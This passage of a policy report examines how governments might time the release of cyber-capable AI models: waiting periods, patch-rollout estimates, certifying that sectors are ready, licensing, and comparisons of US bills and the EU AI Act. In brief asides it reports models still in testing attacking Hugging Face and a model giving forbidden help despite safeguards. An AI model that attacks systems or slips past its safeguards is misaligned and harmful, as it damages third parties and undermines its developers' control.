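If the default is to keep holding the model until the review is finished, these incentives reverse. The developer wants the review to finish, so it answers questions quickly. The agency has much less reason to hurry, because officials can expect blame if a model they approved is used in an attack, but hardly any for useful work that a delay prevented. A shortage of testers then delays every developer's product, whereas under the other default it would lead to the release of untested models.

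A 2025 U.S. Senate bill is closer to this second approach. It would ban deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Because release would depend on the developer's compliance, silence from officials might not be enough to block a model, but a long series of demands for information could be.

Warner's bill is less clear on this point. King & Spalding point out that release would not have to wait for the NSA to finish testing, and that the bill has no provision for tests that take longer than 21 days. In practice, the default would be release. But a developer that fails to give the NSA access on time would have seven days to avoid a fine by withdrawing the model and giving access. After that, it would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. If the developer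 hands the model over late and leaves it on the market, the fine could keep growing until the NSA writes that guidance, even though following it is voluntary. The minimum fine is also small for a company the size of Anthropic. It would take 1,000 days to reach the $100 million in free usage that Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners.

If the agency misses its deadline, whether the model should be released or held by default depends largely on whether a mistaken release can be undone. Release with continued testing is tolerable for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it. The case for a continued hold is much stronger for open weights, which cannot be recalled once others have downloaded them. A bill could reasonably set a different default for each.

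### How much repair fits into the window

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. It uses the lengths that have come up in the American debate: 14, 30, 60 and 90 days. Its assumptions are:

- On day 0 the model finds 500 serious flaws, each in a different program.
- Reviewers confirm ten flaws a day and report them to the maintainers at once, so the last report goes out on day 50.
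- A patch is ready 14 days after each report.
- Every week, 11% of the machines that still lack a patch install it.

The first three numbers are round figures loosely based on Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview. The installation rate, taken from Landolt and colleagues' game, is the only input derived from a measurement. It is an average for software companies, so it probably overstates the rate at a rural hospital.

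A patch that has been available for t weeks has then reached this share of machines:

1 − 0.89^t

The table gives the share of affected machines that are protected against a flaw on the day the window closes.

| Length of window | First flaw in the queue | Average of all 500 | Last flaw in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 23% | 4% | 0% |
| 60 days | 54% | 28% | 0% |
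| 90 days | 72% | 56% | 35% |

Industry's 14-day waiting period would end just as the first patches came out. A 30-day period would do little better, because reviewers would still be working through the queue and the few finished patches would have hardly spread. The second and third months would each make a large difference, but getting the average to 90% would take about six months, far longer than any of the proposals allow.

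Even these figures overstate protection, because they measure it one flaw at a time, while a machine that runs several of the affected programs is exposed as long as any one of them is unpatched. The two-week repair time also looks too short. In the example, maintainers have patched 310 of the 500 flaws by day 45, but they had actually patched only 75 of the roughly 530 flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May, about 45 days after it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's two-week average probably covers only bugs already fixed, which would leave out those that take longer to fix.

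Extra staff would help only modestly. If reviewers confirmed 20 flaws a day, average protection after 90 days would rise from 56% to 65%. If machines instead installed patches at 22% a week, it would rise to 81%. Either change alone would bring average protection after 30 days to only about 8%. For a short waiting period to protect people, a government would therefore have to speed up several steps at once, especially installation, which AI developers control least.

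Reviewers can also examine the worst flaws first, which would move those flaws towards the first column of the table. CISA took a similar approach in June, when it ordered federal civilian agencies to prioritise patching by risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. But reviewers need to know which flaws are the worst before examining them, and the model's own ratings are only a rough guide, as Mythos Preview's inflated ratings showed.

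The calculation assumes that repair begins on the first day, which might not happen under the American AI Security Act. If the NSA tested a model for 30 days before passing its findings to maintainers, then used the extension to finish its review, the public would wait 60 days but maintainers would have only 30 days to make repairs. Average protection on release day would then be 4% instead of 28%. Sharing findings from the start would therefore add as much protection as a second month of waiting.

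### Whether the patches give the flaws away

Attackers can work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes, as they do in Landolt and colleagues' game, and they don't need the new model to do it. This is especially easy with open-source software because the changed code is public.

A patch window therefore creates some danger. In the example, maintainers have published patches for 160 flaws by day 30, and those patches have reached an average of 12% of the affected machines. The patches give an attacker with last year's model clues to flaws that most affected machines still have. By day 60, maintainers have published patches for 460 flaws, and those patches have reached an average of 30% of the affected machines.

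How much this adds to the harm is uncertain, because the attacker still has to turn each clue into a working exploit. The PHP case doesn't resolve this uncertainty, since the first recorded attempt came four days before the patches. The flaws are still worth fixing. Without repairs, anyone who got the new model on release day could look for all 500, and every machine would be vulnerable.

Maintainers can reduce early clues by holding finished patches back and publishing them together, as Mozilla did with its Firefox repairs. This is fairly easy for a browser maker because it controls the whole program and can update most copies automatically. For 500 separate programs, somebody would have to coordinate the date. The clearinghouse in the June order could do this if the maintainers agreed.

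Holding back finished patches also delays protection. If all 500 patches came out together on day 64, when the last one was ready, attackers would get no clues from them before then. But average protection on day 90 would be 35%, compared with 56% if each patch were released as soon as it was ready. If the waiting period ended on day 60, the public would get the model four days before the first patch.

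## Certifying that a sector is ready

A fixed waiting period ends on a set date, even if nobody has installed a patch. Under a readiness condition, the wait would end when a regulator certified that the sectors at risk could withstand attacks that use the model, however long that took. This ties release directly to protection, but it works only if the regulator can tell when a sector is ready.

### What the rule would have to specify

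A legislator writing a readiness condition would have to settle six things:

- Which sectors count, and which organisations within them. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so "the water sector" could mean all of them or only the few hundred largest.
- What standard an operator has to meet, such as installing an urgent patch within 14 days or being able to run the plant by hand for three days.
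- Who certifies: the operator itself, a private auditor or a government examiner.
- What evidence the certifier needs, which could be anything from a signed statement to a simulated attack.
- How much of the sector has to pass, and whether to count operators or the people they serve.
- When a certificate lapses, for example after a year or when a more capable model appears.

Suppose sector 1 reaches the required level on day t₁, sector 2 on day t₂, and so on. The release date is then the latest of these days:

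T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The developer can't release the model until the slowest sector qualifies, so adding a sector to the list can delay a release but never bring it forward. If one sector never qualifies, the developer can never release the model.

Agreeing on the definitions could take years, since "ready" is at least as hard to define as a reportable cyber incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents to the government, there is still no settled definition of which incidents count.

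### The nearest proposals

No bill, regulator or think tank appears to have proposed a readiness condition in full. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) surveyed the main American proposals on November 30. They include off switches, incident reports, outside auditors and testers chosen by the government, and nearly all the duties fall on developers. The duties in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, also fall on developers, who would have to plan for severe risks and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A developer could meet all these requirements while hospitals were still running unpatched software.

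Senator Mark Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes a little closer. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, much as US health officials set biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory needs the right containment before it handles a dangerous pathogen, which is a kind of readiness condition. But Kelly's framework puts the AI developer in the laboratory's position, and it does not make release wait until hospitals and water utilities are ready.

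The White House's abandoned May draft would have helped security testers in fields such as finance and healthcare get access to new models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The testers could have learned where their own systems were weak, but this access was part of a voluntary review, not a test that a sector had to pass.

Commey, whose welfare model casts doubt on fixed windows, gives the most useful list of what to check. A defender-first release should depend on four milestones:

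- developers of the affected software have tested patches;
- defenders have protected the assets at risk;
- the work covers the open-source components that other software depends on;
- organisations that could not manage the repairs alone have had help.

Commey sets no pass mark for any of these and assigns no regulator to certify them. The first is the easiest to count. Patch the Planet is a project by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits to repair open-source software. On October 25, its public dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 projects. According to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), the project had written 679 patches and maintainers had accepted 466. That is fewer than one accepted patch for every four findings, although not all the findings are confirmed serious flaws.

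Trail of Bits also reviewed more than 130 changes that maintainers had already merged and found 21 regressions, where a change broke or slowed something else. The company says none of them weakened a security protection. Still, the risk of regressions gives an engineer good reason to wait before installing a new patch on a water plant's control system, so a readiness standard has to leave time for testing.

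Protected assets are much harder to count, because someone has to check what each operator has installed. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse created under the June order, might eventually supply the figures. In its July announcement, the White House reported that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for repair times or harm prevented.

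OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on October 21, 2026, shares the aim of a readiness condition. It is a blueprint for helping defenders "find and fix weaknesses before cyber offensive capabilities become widely available". OpenAI wants governments to require developers, firms that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. This duty would fall on some operators as well as on AI companies, but it would not determine when a model could be released. If a hospital broke the rules by ignoring the duty, the developer could still release its model.

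The blueprint also gives a reason to doubt that any short hold could make a sector ready. It traces much of the problem to decades of insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. A few months' delay might be enough to patch a particular set of flaws, but it won't fix the underfunding.

Other researchers would work on defences without delaying the model's release. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose speeding up the development of technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. They also want policies to slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, a criterion that would be hard for a readiness condition to meet.

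### What a certificate could measure

Regulators already have several ways to check an organisation's defences. Some test whether the organisation follows a rule, and others test whether an attacker can get in.

CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. A 2021 directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix newly catalogued flaws. A regulator could extend such a deadline to hospitals or utilities and count how many met it. This would take little effort, because scanners can spot many unpatched machines from outside, but it would only measure compliance. A flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has exploited it, and the worry is that a new model will find flaws nobody has exploited yet, so a utility with a perfect record could still be vulnerable. The record is more useful as a measure of speed, since a utility that fixed its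 last twenty catalogued flaws on time will probably fix the next one quickly too.

Electricity has stricter rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid and the plants and control centres that run it. For their more important systems, operators have to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk without it. An operator with such a plan can therefore comply fully while a known flaw stays open for months. Auditors mostly check records, so their audits too mainly measure compliance. The standards do require active vulnerability tests of the most important systems every three years, which is closer to measuring resistance.

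Banks face the most realistic tests. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing, usually every three years. Testers study who is likely to attack the bank and how, then spend at least 12 weeks trying to break into its live systems while most of its staff are unaware of the test. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. These tests measure how well a bank resists attack, but they have no pass mark. The EU supervisor's attestation confirms only that the bank carried out the test properly, so a bank can receive it even if the testers broke in. The bank must also fix the weaknesses they found.

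To use these tests as a readiness condition, a regulator would have to add a pass mark. It would also need testers as capable as the new model, since surviving a human team in 2025 shows little about surviving GPT-6.2 Astra. The obvious choice is the model awaiting release. Senator Warner's bill would allow something close to this through its secure test-bed for infrastructure operators.

The other difficulty is the staff and money that testing requires. If each test takes at least 12 weeks, one team can do about four a year, so testing 1,000 water utilities in a year would take about 250 teams. The government's centre for testing AI models has a budget of about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh, and it deals with only a handful of developers. Under a readiness condition, a shortage of testers would delay the model's release.

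A regulator could save most of the cost of testing all 1,000 utilities by testing a random sample. If testers attacked 50 utilities and all 50 passed, the regulator could be about 95% confident that no more than roughly 6% of the sector would fail the same test. Fifty teams could test the sample in a single round. This would be enough for a decision about release, which requires certifying the sector but not each utility. However, many small utilities would probably fail, and the regulator would then know only that the sector was not ready.

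Certification could also test how well organisations recover from attacks. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, an opinion piece, argues that rigid checklists go out of date almost at once and that organisations should assume attackers will get in. A regulator could time how long a utility takes to restore its systems from clean backups, or how long it can supply water with its computers off. These results would stay valid for longer because they depend much less on which flaws a new model finds. But they are a poor measure of how safe a hospital's patient records are, because restoring a backup does not undo the theft of data.

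### The Year 2000 comparison

Regulators have checked the readiness of whole sectors before. In the 1990s many programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared the programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. US bank regulators set milestones, including a June 30, 1999, deadline for finishing tests of the most important systems. Examiners rated each bank's preparations as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory, and regulators could take action against banks that fell behind. The electricity industry reported its progress through NERC, which let a utility declare itself ready with limited exceptions. To encourage companies to share information, a 1998 law protected honest statements about their readiness from many lawsuits.

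The date was fixed, so everyone had to adapt to it, and a bank that did nothing could expect its own systems to fail. Under a readiness condition, the release date would depend on when operators were ready, so an operator that prepared slowly would get more time.

Testing was also simpler in 1999. A bank could set a computer's clock forward to January 1, 2000, and see what broke. The nearest equivalent for a new AI model is to let it attack a copy of the bank's systems, but a failed attack proves less than a clock test did, because the model might succeed on another attempt or with better instructions. Once a bank fixed a date bug, it stayed fixed, whereas a bank would have to prove its readiness again for each new model.

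Very little broke on January 1, 2000, but countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which weakens the case for readiness ratings. The ratings did give regulators an early list of banks that needed attention, which may be the most useful thing to copy.

Publishing such a list today would be dangerous, because attackers could use a register of uncertified water utilities to choose targets. But if the process were completely secret, developers could not tell why their models were on hold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests dividing the information as American export controls have long done, with public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, and classified assessment methods. A readiness regulator could likewise publish the standard, the deadlines and each sector's overall score, and keep individual operators' results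 confidential.

### A hard case: 1,000 water utilities

Suppose a readiness condition requires 95% of 1,000 water utilities to hold a certificate. When 950 do, the regulator declares the sector ready. Before the developer releases the model, defenders testing it find a serious flaw in a program that 600 of the utilities use to control their pumps remotely. The program is equally common among certified and uncertified utilities, so 570 of the 600 are certified.

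All 600 utilities are exposed. The certificates were accurate when the regulator issued them, because each utility had installed every patch that existed. If the regulator now suspends the exposed utilities' certificates, the certified share drops from 95% to 38%.

In late 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard exploited a shared weakness of this kind. They took over a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and broke into dozens of devices of the same make elsewhere. Many still had the manufacturer's default password or none at all. A basic compliance check would have caught that, so such checks are worth having even though they would miss the new flaw in the example.

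Suspending certificates whenever someone finds a flaw would create an incentive not to look for flaws. The sector would appear less ready the harder defenders looked, and a developer waiting to release its model would prefer that nobody examined the pump software until after the release. The regulator could avoid this by certifying how fast a utility repairs its systems. The 570 utilities would then keep their certificates as long as they installed the patch by a deadline. The deadline would have to require faster patching than is current practice, since at the 11% a week assumed earlier, only half of the utilities would have the patch after six weeks.

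Attaching a condition to the program itself would also make sense. One supplier has to write and test one patch, and the regulator can track its installation at 600 sites. That is far less work than examining 1,000 utilities, and it addresses the flaw that could cause failures at many sites at once.

The 50 uncertified utilities might be villages with 1% of the sector's customers, or they might include its largest city, so the regulator should count people as well as utilities. Instead of holding the model back for the whole country, it could order the 30 of them that use the program to disconnect it from the internet and send staff to operate the pumps until the patch is installed. This would be expensive and unpleasant for a small utility, but probably much cheaper than a national delay.

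A figure of 95% would be too high for the real water sector. Under a 2018 law, water systems serving more than 3,300 people have to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have assessed their risks, including cyber risks, but they don't have to submit the assessment. In May 2024, the EPA reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of that law. The EPA had also tried in 2023 to make states check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the requirement after three states and two industry groups challenged it in court. A readiness condition for water would therefore need a certifier with clear legal powers before it needed a better test.

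### Slow operators, vetoes and the next model

If every utility had to pass, the release would have to wait for the last one. If each of the 1,000 utilities had a 99% chance of being ready by day 90, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would be ready is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Requiring only 95% of them, or 950, to pass solves this, because about 990 would be ready. But some people's water supply would then be less well protected on release day, so the regulator needs other measures for the utilities that haven't passed.

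Even with a threshold, some companies could still block a release on their own. The maker of the pump software could hold up 600 utilities by releasing its patch late. Microsoft and Google both write software that nearly every sector uses and both develop AI models, so a late patch from either could delay a competitor's release, even without bad faith. A large operator could also withhold its certificate until it was paid, because the certificate would be worth a great deal to a developer that needed only a few more.

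Slow operators would benefit even without bargaining. A hospital that put off its upgrades would save money and help keep a dangerous model off the market, while the developer and its customers bore the cost of the delay. The best reply is a maximum hold. If H is the last day on which the government may hold the model, the release date becomes:

T = min(H, max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ))

With the limit H set at 180 days, a hospital would know that the model could be released by then even if the hospital wasn't ready, much as banks knew that January 1, 2000, would come. Being ready early could only bring the release forward, and nobody could block it forever. The limit should also reflect how soon attackers are likely to get a comparable model elsewhere.

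But a maximum hold requires a government to allow a model's release even if its own regulator has just found a sector unready. If an attack followed, the press would report that finding prominently, so officials would be under heavy pressure to extend the hold. The law could set automatic duties in advance for uncertified operators, such as taking remote-control software offline on day H. Kornbluh recommends rules that take effect automatically when agencies miss their deadlines, as Congress once imposed for hazardous waste, and the law could use the same method for operators.

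Public funding addresses another cause of delay, the shortage of money and staff at many small operators. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on September 3, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Congress set aside the same amount over four years for state and local cybersecurity in its 2021 infrastructure law. However, Exame describes OpenAI's commitment as six months of subsidised access to tools rather than cash, and a utility with no spare engineer may have little use for a cheaper model. A readiness condition would give developers a stronger reason to pay for repairs, because each sector that qualified sooner could bring their release date forward. Governments could pay operators as they met each milestone, so that operators did not receive more money for falling behind.

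OpenAI's April plan would reach small operators through security companies that manage many customers' systems. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto those companies. If one company had remote access to 200 water utilities, it would be a shared component, so a regulator would have to examine it as carefully as the pump software.

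Certifying sectors one at a time helps only if the model's release can also be divided. A regulator could certify banks in March and hospitals in September, but a developer can't release a model in March that is able to attack only banks. The developer could instead offer the model for office work immediately and restrict its advanced cyber functions until the slower sectors qualified, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. People can sometimes get around such restrictions, and the approach would not work for open-weight models because skilled users can remove the restrictions.

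Certification would have to start again with each new model. If models kept coming out every eleven weeks, the interval between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a bank tested every three years could face 14 new models between tests. Under a system like Kelly's hazard levels, a sector could instead be certified for a level, and its certificate would remain valid until a model reached the next level. The levels would have to be narrow enough to separate models with substantially different capabilities. OpenAI puts both Astra models at its Critical level, although the newer one did much better in the company's browser-attack test. A regulator relying on that level alone would have accepted the first model's certificates for the second.

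## Licensing and pre-release approval

Under a licensing system, it is illegal to release a model without a government licence. The developer has to apply for one and bears the burden of proving that the model meets a legal standard. That standard could cover only the model, or it could also include how well hospitals and water utilities can defend themselves against cyberattacks.

Proposals for "vetting" or "approval" often contain something weaker than a licence:

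- Notice: the developer tells a regulator about a model and may then release it.
- Audit: an outsider checks the developer's safety procedures, and the model can stay on the market in the meantime.
- Emergency stop: release is lawful until an official forbids it, and the official has to justify the order.

The difference between an emergency-stop law and a licensing law matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If testers can't tell whether a model's safeguards will stop determined hackers, an official using an emergency-stop law has too little evidence to block the release, so the developer may go ahead. A licensing law would keep the same model off the market because the developer hasn't shown that the safeguards are good enough.

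In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how licensing could develop from weaker requirements. Developers would first notify the government of very large training runs. Later they would submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do, and eventually they might need approval before training began. After training, at a separate "release gate", regulators would use independent tests to decide whether the model could be deployed. They could first require the developer to run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further.

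Requiring approval before training could reduce dangers that arise before release, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by models OpenAI was still testing. But nobody can measure a model's hacking ability before it is trained, so governments have to judge cyber readiness mostly when deciding whether to approve a release.

### The comparison with drug approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove advanced AI systems safe before release. He compared this to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. The White House then softened its position, according to *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of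 staff, said the White House was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

Drug approval is a true licence because a company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA accepts the company's evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use.

Much of that evidence comes from clinical trials, which compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. The results carry over to later patients because human bodies hardly change between the trial and the sale. Results from tests of hacking ability carry over less well, because the harm also depends on who attacks and which systems are unpatched. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw in hospital software in half of its attempts. In March, 80% of hospitals have the flaw, and by September patches have cut that to 20%. The model's score stays the same, so a regulator who looked only at the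 score would make the same decision in September as in March, even though far fewer hospitals are exposed.

In a staged release, a few partners use the model before the public does, somewhat as in a trial. Because those partners are vetted defenders, the people least likely to misuse the model, a month without misuse among them shows little about what other users would do.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, developers would have tested how far a model raised cyber and weapons risks above a baseline, meaning what a person could do without any such model. This test can reward poor defences. Hackers who broke into water-plant controllers in 2023 often needed only the manufacturer's default password, so a frontier model would have added almost nothing. Once a plant changes its password, perhaps only an attacker with a frontier model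 can get in. The plant is safer, but the model's measured contribution to the risk has gone up. The new password would therefore support release under a readiness condition but could weigh against it under the baseline test.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, called an indication. A regulator could similarly license a model for office work and reserve its advanced cyber functions for vetted defenders. OpenAI voluntarily divided access this way for GPT-6 Astra. Doctors may prescribe a drug for other uses, but the patient still needs the approval of a doctor and a pharmacist. On a public AI service, the developer's safeguards are the only check. In OpenAI's test, Astra gave forbidden help in about one attempt in twelve. If attempts were independent, someone who made twelve would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once, although the developer might notice and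 close the account.

A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers faster than a drug company can recall a drug from pharmacies. But any exploits that attackers have already written with the model will keep working until someone patches the affected systems.

Pesticides are a closer comparison than medicines, because much of the harm can fall on people who never chose to use the product. A manufacturer has to register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and the EPA considers the risks to bystanders. Using the product in a way that conflicts with its label is illegal. Only certified applicators, or people they supervise, may use the most hazardous products, which resembles a trusted-access programme for defenders. Pests also develop resistance, much as attackers adapt to safeguards. However, the EPA doesn't delay a pesticide's sale until bystanders have taken precautions. A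 readiness condition would add roughly that kind of delay.

### Two earlier bills

Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance bill in December 2024. It would have required developers to run an evaluation designed by a new Commerce Department office and submit the results with written notice. The office could then have reviewed the model within 90 days and forbidden deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. Anyone who knowingly deployed a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

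But the bill did not expressly stop a developer from releasing its model during the review. The Commerce Secretary could have barred this by regulation. Otherwise, a developer could have published the weights the day after giving notice, and thousands of people could have had copies by the time it received a prohibition three months later.

With a waiting period, the process could have taken about nine months. A developer that lost the first review could ask for a second and appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and each of the three stages could take 90 days.

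In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would run the bill's evaluation programme, and testers would attack models at least as cleverly as real adversaries are likely to. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

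As Biometric Update describes the bill, a developer would have to take part in the programme to release a model, but would not have to pass a test. A developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after an alarming report. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and its tasks would include recommending a permanent system, which might involve licences. The bill is therefore better suited to gathering evidence for a licensing law than to stopping a particular release.

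### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines notice, audit and an emergency stop. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party.

Under one clause of the bill, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and developers would not have to pass a safety test to file one. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day.

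The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer keeps catastrophic risks acceptable. The bill defines these risks as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh them. If the IVO finds that a model fails this standard and poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

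The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, so a hold could last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

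An IVO would see models that the developer uses only internally, so it could give a warning before release. But the 72-hour period starts when the IVO reaches its conclusion, and nothing requires it to reach one before the release date. A developer could publish a new model's weights while the IVO was still reviewing the test results.

The definition of catastrophic risk also fits cyber harm badly. It requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. But a model that makes ordinary hacking easier is most likely to lead to many modest attacks on poorly defended organisations. If it helped criminals carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks that each did $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but each attack would fall far below the threshold. A lawyer could argue that attacks through one shared flaw are a single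 incident, but the definition doesn't settle the point.

The audits would also start slowly. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and the first IVO got its licence in late August, when the rules were due, the largest developers would have until late August 2028 to hire one.

### Vetting, contracts and permits

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked. He wants every frontier model vetted before release and kept off the market if it fails. CAISI or licensed IVOs would do the vetting, advised by agencies that hold classified information. Decisions to block or release a model would be temporary and reversible as far as possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get the model first.

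Sexton gives no deadline for decisions and no rule for late ones. Both would matter a great deal, because he also thinks CAISI's budget of $15 million a year (about $10 million according to Kornbluh) is too small to assess models systematically. He asks for at least $100 million. To support his proposal, he says that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify the safety of their own vehicles and the regulator relies on later checks and recalls. This system is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Sexton's proposal.

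In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested a milder penalty. Companies would have to pass a review of their models' cyberattack and weapons capabilities to be eligible for government contracts, the Singaporean news outlet CNA reported. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A company that failed could still sell the model to other customers, so the pressure to pass would depend on how much it wanted federal work. Anthropic, already in a dispute with the Department of War, might have had less to lose than its rivals.

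Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in September with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. According to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would license developers, authorise advanced development and adjust the threshold for what counts as advanced, and the worst violators could go to prison for 20 years.

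This is a licence in the strict sense, and it applies well before release. The pause would give defenders time, but its length would depend on how quickly officials could set up a department and write its rules, which has little to do with how fast hospitals install patches.

The bill might also ban cyber-capable models outright. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If meeting that criterion alone classed a model as superintelligence, a model like GPT-6 Astra could never get a permit, however well defenders had prepared.

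### How the designs compare

The table includes the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators a power to restrict models that are already on the market.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Standard | If nobody decides | Cyber risk and defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance Act (2024) | More than 10²⁶ training operations, plus broad or hazardous capabilities | Commerce Department | Developer has sufficiently reduced cyber and weapons risks | Release | Cyber test against a baseline; no readiness test |
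| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Developer takes part in testing | Release if the developer is complying | Tests cover threats to infrastructure; no known readiness test |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations; IVOs only for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary | No imminent catastrophic risk | Release | Large cyber incidents count; no readiness test |
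| Third Way (2026) | Training volume and capability | CAISI or IVOs | Model is safe to release | Not specified | Defenders get first access |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) | Spending on computing or AI revenue | CAISI, with a Commerce enforcement office | Model passes a security review | Release without eligibility for contracts | Cyberattack test; no known readiness test |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (2026) | Threshold set by a new department | The new department | The department's rules | Hold | Hacking ability may lead to a ban; no known readiness test |
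| EU AI Act (powers since August 2026) | Usually more than 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | No serious, substantiated concern about systemic risk | Release | Offensive cyber capability counts; no readiness test |

None of these designs makes release depend on whether defenders are ready. Third Way's comes closest because it would give defenders the model first. But nobody would check what they had done with it before the public got access.

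A Commerce Secretary could perhaps use the FRONTIER Act for a similar purpose. An emergency order can apply to particular categories of people, so it could restrict a model to vetted defenders. The order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary might require that certain patches ship first. But the order would still need a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and a court might reject a condition that the developer could not meet itself.

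Under the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, CISA could have made grants to maintainers of critical open-source software, and large developers would have had to give those maintainers access to their models for security work (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). The FRONTIER Act left out this direct help for defenders. The draft would still have let a developer release a model to maintainers and the public on the same day.

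The triggers also track cyber risk poorly. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. OpenAI's lighter, cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached the same Critical level as GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to exempt harmless large models, but could not lower it to cover a dangerous smaller one. The capability threshold in Trump's June order avoids this problem.

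### The European Union's market powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bills' threshold. The Act's preamble mentions offensive cyber capability as one of the risks.

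The Commission can demand documents and access to a model for its own evaluation. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, and the Commission has to justify stepping in, so this power is not a licence. The Commission could step in too late for open weights. But its power is broader than the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, since it doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

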